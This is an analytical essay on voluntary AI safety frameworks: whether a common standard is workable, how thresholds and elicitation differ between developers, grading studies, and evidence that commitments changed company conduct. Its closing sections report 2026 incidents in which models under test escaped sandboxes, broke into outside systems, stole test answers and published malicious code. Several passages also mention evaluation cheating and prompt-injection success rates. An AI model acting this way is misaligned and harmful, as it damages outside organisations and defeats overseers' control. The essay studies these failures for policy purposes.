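On paper, at least, this deals with the fear that a common standard would drag the better companies down. But the minimum is still one week, and the sixth company can still release its models sooner. The five might then drift towards one week as well, especially if customers and officials treat compliance as proof of safety. Publishing how far each company exceeds the minimum, as a grade would, could give the five some reward for their extra effort.

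The members could also agree to raise the minimum as practice improves. For example, once four of the six had used a safeguard for a year, it could become compulsory for all of them. The least willing company would lose its veto, and companies would have to adopt safeguards that they now copy from each other by choice. But that company could still leave, unless a law or its customers required it to be a member. Some companies might also avoid adopting an expensive safeguard so that they don't become the fourth and trigger the requirement.

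A minimum standard based on what companies already do may not be good enough. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". Every company could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to stop such attackers from stealing a model. This kind of standard does little to answer people who think companies should stop until they have adequate safeguards.

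A common standard is easier to reconcile with experimentation if it does not prescribe particular techniques. It could require companies to test major models, report the results in a common form and give outside reviewers access. Karnofsky suggests similar laws that would require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies.

### What would change each side's mind

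In September 2024, Karnofsky thought that practices might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years, and that governments could then regulate on the basis of commitments that had "proven practical to implement". Those two years have passed, and at least one set of safeguards seems to fit that description. Anthropic says it has been able to run its level 3 protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at reasonable cost. There is now a good case for requiring something similar of every developer whose models pose the same danger. The case for a common threshold on automated AI research is much weaker, since Anthropic has had to revise its own threshold twice in 2026.

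Supporters of experimentation should not wait for certainty, though, because the tests may never look mature if new models keep arriving before studies of the old ones finish. Karnofsky himself warns that waiting until the science is settled could leave it "in its infancy too long".

Some early critics asked mainly for candour. Wasil would have been more sympathetic if the policies' supporters had also said they would welcome a moratorium, a global limit on computing power or a licensing system. Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state their limits at the start. Anthropic now comes closer to this by calling its policy a "voluntary framework" and being open about its limits. But it became more candid by withdrawing firmer promises, which the critics had not asked for.

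Others would accept only binding rules. In June 2026, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed a White House executive order as a step in the right direction but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). In October 2025, the institute had organised a call to pause work on superintelligence until it is "proven safe and controllable" (Axios, *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, 2025). People who hold this view could accept a common standard if it were law and made such proof a condition of development. They would then have to say what counts as proof, which would require much better tests than companies have now.

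## Whether thresholds and tests can be made comparable

A minimum standard works only if people can tell which models it covers. If two companies have equally dangerous models but only one concludes that its model has crossed a threshold, a common rule about what to do at that threshold will bind only that company. The dispute over a single standard therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether companies can test models in a way that gives the same result whoever does the testing.

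At present, companies' thresholds and tests mostly can't be made comparable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What two companies would have to agree on

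A verdict of "safe enough to release" means the same thing at two companies only if six things match:

1. **The threat.** One company may have in mind a lone criminal attacking a small business, and another a government attacking a power grid. A model could help the criminal a great deal and the government hardly at all.
2. **The threshold.** The companies need the same answer to how much help is too much, and the same baseline to measure that help against.
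3. **The test.** A quiz about hacking and an attack on a simulated network measure different skills.
4. **The elicitation.** The same model does better with good tools, more computing time and extra training.
5. **The judgement that safeguards suffice.** One company may be satisfied when its filters stop ordinary users. Another may want specialists to fail after weeks of trying.
6. **The risk accepted.** Two companies could agree that a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

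Agreeing on a list of threats is easier than agreeing on thresholds and tests for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but the policy it published in the same month has no threshold for these threats.

Safeguards also differ in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to break the safeguards on several developers' models. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the results by the trade body techUK, the level of protection "varies substantially across developers".

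### How elicitation can reverse a verdict

Suppose two companies both require stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores 40% or more on a particular hacking test. Both test the same model. Company A types in the problems and records the answers, and the model scores 20%. Company B gives the model hacking tools and some extra training, and it scores 45%. Both companies follow the policy exactly, yet Company A releases the model with its ordinary safeguards while Company B holds it back.

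A common standard could end the disagreement by requiring both companies to use plain prompting. Both would then record 20%, but a criminal with the right tools would still get 45% from the model. Requiring strong elicitation would be safer, but the standard would then have to specify the tools, training and computing time, and be updated as better methods appeared.

Another option is a safety buffer. If companies had to act at 15% with plain prompting, Company A's result would also trigger the safeguards. But the right buffer depends on how much tools and training add, which could change with each new model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists buffers and testing frequency among the ways companies' frameworks differ.

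Real tests show the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anterola and colleagues report that letting a model use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company could therefore keep a model under a threshold by ending the test early. The institute has also found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast AI appears to be advancing.

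Comparability also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two out of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten attempts in one report and six out of ten in a later one.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Two companies could run identical tests and get different scores because only one noticed the cheating.

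### An attempt at common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for each of three risks, with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter one. They make the most progress on cyberattacks and AI research, and conclude that nobody yet has the evidence to set a defensible threshold for biological weapons.

A model would reach the lowest proposed threshold for cyberattacks by completing the UK institute's simulated attack even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens and the same testing software for every model. No model released before 2026 had done so. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy called for no response to Mythos Preview, which had done better on the same test. The proposed rule would have required both companies to act.

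One lucky success is enough to trigger the rule, even though it is meant to guard against flukes. The rule requires the lowest success rate consistent with a model's results to be above zero, but with the statistical method the paper uses, this happens whenever the model succeeds even once. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The paper rightly recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, but a common standard would have to fix the same number for everyone.

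Models have also improved since April, so the lowest threshold may soon cover every leading developer, if it doesn't already. The paper proposes higher thresholds for models that find new vulnerabilities by themselves or break into well-defended systems. These would matter more to a company deciding what to do with its next model.

To work out what safeguards are enough, the paper estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from each success. It calculates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime damage. To keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open release would give them.

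These figures are too uncertain to put in a rule. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they leave out how AI helps defenders. The calculation is still useful because it shows what companies would need to measure, such as how often banned users get back in and how often filters fail. It also makes the accepted risk explicit, because someone has to choose the $1 billion figure, and a company that thinks it too strict can argue for another.

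Biology thresholds are harder to compare, even though the companies' thresholds for help to novices look alike. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the company's lower threshold. It added that many models already met its higher threshold, for novel weapons, if that threshold was taken "at face value", but that this literal reading didn't capture the danger it had in mind. Anthropic has since made its wording more specific. If the company that wrote a threshold can't apply it with confidence, other companies are unlikely to apply it the same way.

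The tests for biology are also incomplete. Making and using a biological weapon takes several stages, and the existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning. Experts have not agreed on tests for the later practical stages, where physical obstacles and hands-on skill matter more. A model that triples the chance of getting through the planning stage triples the overall chance of success, but that chance stays tiny if attempts almost always fail at the later stages. Companies can't translate a high score on a biology test into a level of risk without knowing more about those stages.

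For automated AI research, the paper proposes measuring how fast AI is progressing, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a new model has broken it, rather than estimating harm. It says a threshold of this kind already fits the language of all three leading developers. That may be too optimistic, because Anthropic's threshold also depends on whether automation caused a speed-up. Developers could agree on how to measure progress long before they agreed on what caused it.

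### Grading the frameworks

A simpler way to compare policies is to grade them. In 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators, such as whether a company builds in safety margins. It suggested that graders could use surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts give grades, discuss their reasons and then grade again. It did not grade any companies, and it gave every criterion the same weight. It also included no model clauses, so a company with a poor grade might not know what to write instead.

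Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the idea into practice. They worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and one of them is Siméon Campos, the early critic of responsible scaling policies. They marked twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally:

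- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has thought of yet;
- analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk to accept;
- reducing risks through safeguards, and checking that the safeguards keep working;
- governance, such as who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

Each criterion receives one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Definite commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed every score. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

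| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
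| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best clause on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any group. Some of the weakest points are things that must match before verdicts can be compared. No company states the risk it will accept in terms of both the severity and the likelihood of a disaster. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what chance of it would be too high.

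The scores depend heavily on the graders' judgement. No company got more than 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. This seems harsh on xAI, whose policy limits how many restricted requests a finished model may answer, though the graders may have counted that limit elsewhere. The graders put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things outside the frameworks. The authors disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

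The study checks only whether a framework contains a clause, not whether the clause is any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. The score for Anthropic is also outdated, because it is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with less binding rules.

### What the 54% means for a common standard

A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve their policies a great deal without inventing anything. Companies outside the leading five have the best clause on 16 of the 65 criteria. For example, G42 promises yearly outside audits, and Naver, a South Korean developer, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

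But combining the best of current practice would help least with comparability. The score for governance could rise to 75%, because some companies already have good rules on committees, audits and reporting. The score for risk analysis, which includes thresholds and the level of risk accepted, could rise only to 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry needs to adopt existing methods for governance but may still have to invent new ones for risk analysis.

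The scores also show that a standard containing only what all twelve companies already promise would be weak. It could not score higher than Cohere on any criterion, so its total could not exceed Cohere's 8%.

The 54% score is measured against an ideal that the paper adapts from other industries, so it does not mean "about half safe". The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in a field this young. No one knows whether clauses from a dozen companies would work well together.

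### What the developers have agreed

The main industry attempt to agree on methods comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports an emerging consensus on three areas that frameworks should cover: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. It also describes two kinds of threshold that most frameworks use in sequence. A model meets the "enabling capability" threshold if it could make a disaster possible without further safeguards. The company then uses a second threshold to judge whether its safeguards have made it acceptable to release the model or continue training it.

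The members have not agreed on a baseline for risk. In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 for its first assessment of a model. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon instead asked what a new model added to the tools people already had. A fixed baseline makes assessments easier to compare across companies, but it can hold back a careful developer after its rivals have released equally capable models.

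A moving baseline can allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company must act if its model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than with existing tools. Five companies release models one after another, and each raises the chance by 10%. None of them crosses the threshold, but together they raise the chance by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). With a fixed baseline, the second model would have crossed the threshold, at 21%.

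The Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safeguards at least as strict as the current level across the industry, and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company's safeguards from falling behind those of its rivals, but it would not help if all of them were too lax. The Forum leaves open how much risk is acceptable and says the wider public should help decide.

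Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common shortcut in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed. If the new model does consistently worse on biology tests, for example, it probably poses less risk. This takes little effort and is sensible within one company, but it works between companies only if they use the same tests and share the scores.

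### International and European standards

Formal standards bodies offer a vocabulary that the companies lack. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares five companies' frameworks with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partners. These include ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI and ISO 14971 on medical devices. Several of its authors, including Campos, work at SaferAI, so the memo is not fully independent support for the SaferAI study.

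The standards agree on a process in which an organisation decides how it will judge risks, identifies them, estimates their likelihood and severity, compares the results with its criteria and then reduces the risks that are too high. Top management is responsible throughout. AI companies do many of these things, but they rarely explain why they chose a threshold or how a test score translates into likelihood and severity. It is therefore unclear whether a company's "High" level for cyberattacks represents as much danger as its "High" level for biology.

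Aviation has a more precise standard, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI has no equivalent, and the general ISO standards don't supply one. They also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

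The companies are ahead of the standards in some respects. Some use quick tests for early warning signs to decide when a model needs a deeper examination. General risk standards rarely include this step or mention testing by outsiders. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in three years. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two approaches and link every threshold to likelihood and severity. That would make thresholds much easier to compare, but nobody is obliged to follow the researchers' recommendation.

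European standards could eventually have more influence. The AI Act allows for a standard on frontier models, and a developer that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, but did not ask for thresholds for frontier models. Until a standard on frontier models exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice, which requires measurable risk tiers but lets each company decide where to set them.

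### Guidance from the British and American institutes

The two governments' institutes have made more progress on how to test models than on where to set the thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* addresses the problem of the two companies that get 20% and 45% by calling for rigorous elicitation. If companies followed the same protocol, their scores would be much easier to compare.

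Britain and the United States have also shown that two testers can share a method. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published one preliminary finding, that it trailed the leading American closed models. But a ranking is easier to agree on than a threshold, because the institutes could rank the model without deciding how capable a model must be before its developer should hold it back.

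In July 2026 an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul to continue work on best practice. The UK institute's account of the meeting lists open questions about measurement. In October the institute set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It plans to develop them with industry and others, so they are not yet a finished standard.

American guidance is also unfinished. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on the misuse of AI models, and in 2025 it sought comments on an outline for an AI testing standard. The Forum responded to both. A NIST standard could give developers a common way to run and report tests. They could adopt it without first settling how much risk to accept.

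## Whether commitments have changed what AI companies do

A common standard is worthwhile only if companies act on what they sign. It is hard to prove that signing changes what a company does, because the company might have done the same anyway and outsiders see little beyond what it publishes.

Suppose a developer promises to test its next model for hacking skills and then publishes the results. The results would look the same whether the developer ran the tests because of its promise or because its bank customers ask about security.

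Researchers can ask whether a company kept its promise, whether doing so hurt the company, and whether the promise caused the company to act. They have mostly studied the first question because it is the easiest to check. Acting against its own interests, such as by delaying a launch or publishing embarrassing findings, suggests a company may have been influenced by its promise, since it must have had some reason. But the reason could also be fear of lawsuits or of the danger itself.

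### The White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. For example, three indicators covered the promise to guard model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

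A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team then settled the rest, and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. On the promise to protect children, Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

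On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine others scored between 37% and 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 companies scored zero.

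A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn a point, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so companies can say something useful about their security in public.

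Companies can also get full marks without taking any action. Fourteen scored 100% for watermarking, many of them because they had no models that produced sound or images. The eight companies that had such models averaged 84%.

The 53% therefore measures what companies have shown they do. The true figure could be higher, because some companies may have kept promises without disclosing it. It could also be lower, because the researchers took companies' documents at face value and gave credit for good steps even when other conduct conflicted with them. A low score doesn't always mean a broken promise, because the July 2023 text, read strictly, covered only models more powerful than any then available, and some signatories may never have built one.

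Outsiders can check little about whether companies keep their commitments to share information. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had "successfully shared" such information, but did not say which companies had shared it or what it was about.

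### Why early signatories score higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra months under the commitments explain the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

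The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies do. The six best-scoring companies all signed in July 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Inflection, the only other company that signed then, scored 37%, below the second group's average. Signing early, belonging to the Forum and being a leading developer with a safety team overlap too much among these 16 companies for anyone to separate their effects.

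Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but these reports are also advertising, and companies would surely have published them without a pledge. Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. No customer was asking for that, so the commitments are a more plausible cause.

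A better study would have scored the companies before they signed as well as after. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for future pledges. Each company would report, perhaps six months after signing, what it had done about each promise, so the public could see what had changed. The White House commitments did not require such reports.

### The Seoul deadline

The central promise made in Seoul is much easier to check because it required each company to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025.

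Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) published its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories. Ten had failed to publicly fulfil at least one part of the commitment, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog, and its grades reflect the quality of a framework as well as whether one exists, so other graders might have given Meta a higher grade.

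By a looser count, ten of the original 16 companies had published some kind of framework, according to METR's 2025 list, although xAI's was marked as a draft. xAI published the finished version in August 2025, six months late. So between six and ten of the 16 kept the promise, depending on how much a framework has to contain and how late it can be.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that METR lists as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline in the Seoul commitments. The commitments contain no penalty, so missing the deadline had little consequence for them beyond a bad grade.

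Even so, the Seoul pledge is the best evidence that a joint pledge can make companies do something new. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The other seven published their first ones afterwards, most of them within days of the deadline. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are unlikely to have all independently decided to write such a document in the same fortnight. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, have not published one, although they might not have done so even if they had signed.

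But a company can publish a framework that demands very little, or fail to follow the one it publishes. The institute's reviewers complained that xAI has no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The Seoul pledge produced documents, but showing whether they changed how companies build and release models requires separate evidence.

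### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from bug bounties to whistleblower policies. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B 3.

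The table compares the overall scores with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and adds the latest grade for safety frameworks.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- |
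| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its score. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, but this does not prove that they behaved worse, because the institute had added two headings, on safety incidents and military use, and another expert. Each expert also decides how much weight to give each heading, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

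The index is a poor guide to whether companies keep their word, because a company can evidently earn a higher grade with a fuller policy that binds it less. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same months that it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The experts urged the company to reverse that change, but the new policy was better in other ways, such as its provisions for outside audits.

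The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in the results. It campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and one of the 37 headings is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two headings would not change the ranking much, but a government that wanted an official scorecard would have to remove them.

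The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it. This matters most when it assesses whether companies follow their own frameworks, which is what outsiders would most like to know. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its policy into practice. The index describes OpenAI's implementation as still in progress, two and a half years after the company published the first version of its policy.

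### Safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, which it had not used on any earlier model. It applied them as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but its tests could no longer rule that out.

This is good evidence that the commitment changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic had described level 3 in its first policy, 20 months earlier, and had tied stronger protections to this kind of finding. It then made the finding and applied the protections. The safeguards also have drawbacks, since filters use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic might have added some filters without a policy, but being unable to rule out a risk is a weak reason to burden a flagship product unless the company has already agreed to treat it as enough.

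OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards for the same reason in the same year. According to Bengio and colleagues, who rely on the companies' own reports, the new measures included tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Three companies with differently worded policies therefore responded in the same way to the same kind of evidence. The policies may have caused this, but so may a shared fear of being the company whose model helped someone make a weapon.

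The episode is less impressive because Anthropic narrowed its security promise the same month it came due, excluding some insider threats. Stronger safeguards can also fail after a company adopts them. Judging by developers' figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips hidden instructions to a model, skilled attackers succeed about half the time if they get ten tries. Biology filters may do better, but outsiders have little data to check this.

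### Risk reports that outsiders can criticise

Companies now publish long arguments about the dangers of their own models, which none of them did before 2023. Publishing these arguments lets outsiders dispute them in public. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

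It is hard to think of a commercial reason for a company to publish such a report and then help a critic find fault with it. Anthropic probably did so largely because its policy promises regular Risk Reports. The effect on Anthropic's decisions is less clear, because its executives decide whether to release a model and do not need METR's agreement.

METR was more favourable in its March review of sabotage risk, meaning the risk of deliberate harm by a misaligned model. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

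Anthropic discovered in August that an early version of the same model had broken into real computer systems during a test in January. METR's statement was still accurate because it concerned the released model. But a clean record is less reassuring when a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months. An outside reviewer who relies on a company's records can miss incidents that the company failed to notice.

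### Late and missing reports

Companies have been less reliable when a report might delay a launch. The White House signatories promised to publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, calling the release experimental, and published a short one about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no report at all, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

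Google and OpenAI relied on terms that the commitments had defined loosely, "release" in Google's case and "frontier model" in OpenAI's, and neither said it was breaking a promise. Google's distinction between an experimental model and a finished one is weak, because an experimental model that anyone can use is just as able to cause harm. OpenAI's distinction is more reasonable if its model was less capable than others it had already assessed, but the company made that judgement by itself.

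These lapses were part of a wider pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. If the commitments had strongly influenced developers, transparency should not have fallen while they were in force. California has since made summaries of risk assessments compulsory for large developers, which prevents most arguments of this kind there.

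### The break-ins of 2026

The most severe test of the frameworks came in the summer of 2026, when models being evaluated broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. It was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers.

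The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI later reported that its staff did not stop the test run in response to an alert on 27 June, and that it detected the suspicious activity on 19 July.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and it encouraged other developers to run similar searches. It found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR. In each case, an outside partner had built the test and Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a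 public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Other testers had similar trouble. OpenAI learned on 29 July that its models had reached the internet through another faulty set-up at Irregular, a company that tests models for it. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

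### What the frameworks required

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model with that rating heavily for its own work. OpenAI argued in February that this rule applied only to models that can act on their own for long periods.

The models that attacked Hugging Face acted on their own for days, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have needed the safeguards under OpenAI's own reading of the rule. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where they were. OpenAI could answer that a test is not the same as heavy internal use, and the framework may be loose enough to allow that. But this would leave a large gap in the rule, which is meant to address internal dangers but would not cover a model's most dangerous internal use.

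OpenAI had promised to halt development if its models reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought they had. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered what had happened, but he pointed out that the first definition might not apply, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws the models used may not have been severe enough.

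OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. It said on 28 July that it had shut down the prototype and restricted access to it, and that it would review the incident under its framework. The prototype was the most dangerous model, but OpenAI did not say whether its policy had required it to stop using it. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the company kept its promise.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to respond to its models' hacking skills. The policy does cover misalignment, which Anthropic also checks for in every model before release, but Anthropic concedes that these checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The break-ins happened even though Anthropic may well have followed its policy fully.

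### Why the frameworks did not prevent the break-ins

Frontier safety frameworks assume that a company can find out what a model is able to do and then add the right safeguards. But testing a model's full ability requires switching safeguards off, because a model that refuses to hack will not show how well it can hack. During such a test, the company relies almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment to contain the model. That isolation needs to be stronger the more fully the company brings out the model's abilities, as it is advised to do.

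The eight White House commitments cover testing before release and protecting weights from theft, but not containing a model during testing. They also encourage companies to use outside testers, which is a good idea but adds places where someone can leave a connection open. Anthropic now sets security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. A common standard could easily include such requirements, and companies would not need to agree on a threshold first.

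Testing may be the harder problem. Anthropic re-created one of its incidents in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still alarming. The newer models always said beforehand that they believed the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave if they thought it was real.

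The companies disclosed more than they had promised to. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written duty to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It still published an account within two days of detecting the suspicious activity, although Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Anthropic deserves more credit because it searched for incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

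Anthropic's first account of the incidents was too generous, however. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had ignored strong evidence that they were not in a simulation and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic corrected its account publicly and gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. But for over a month, anyone relying on the voluntary report would have thought the incidents were less serious than the facts showed.

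### Whether a promise made OpenAI stop

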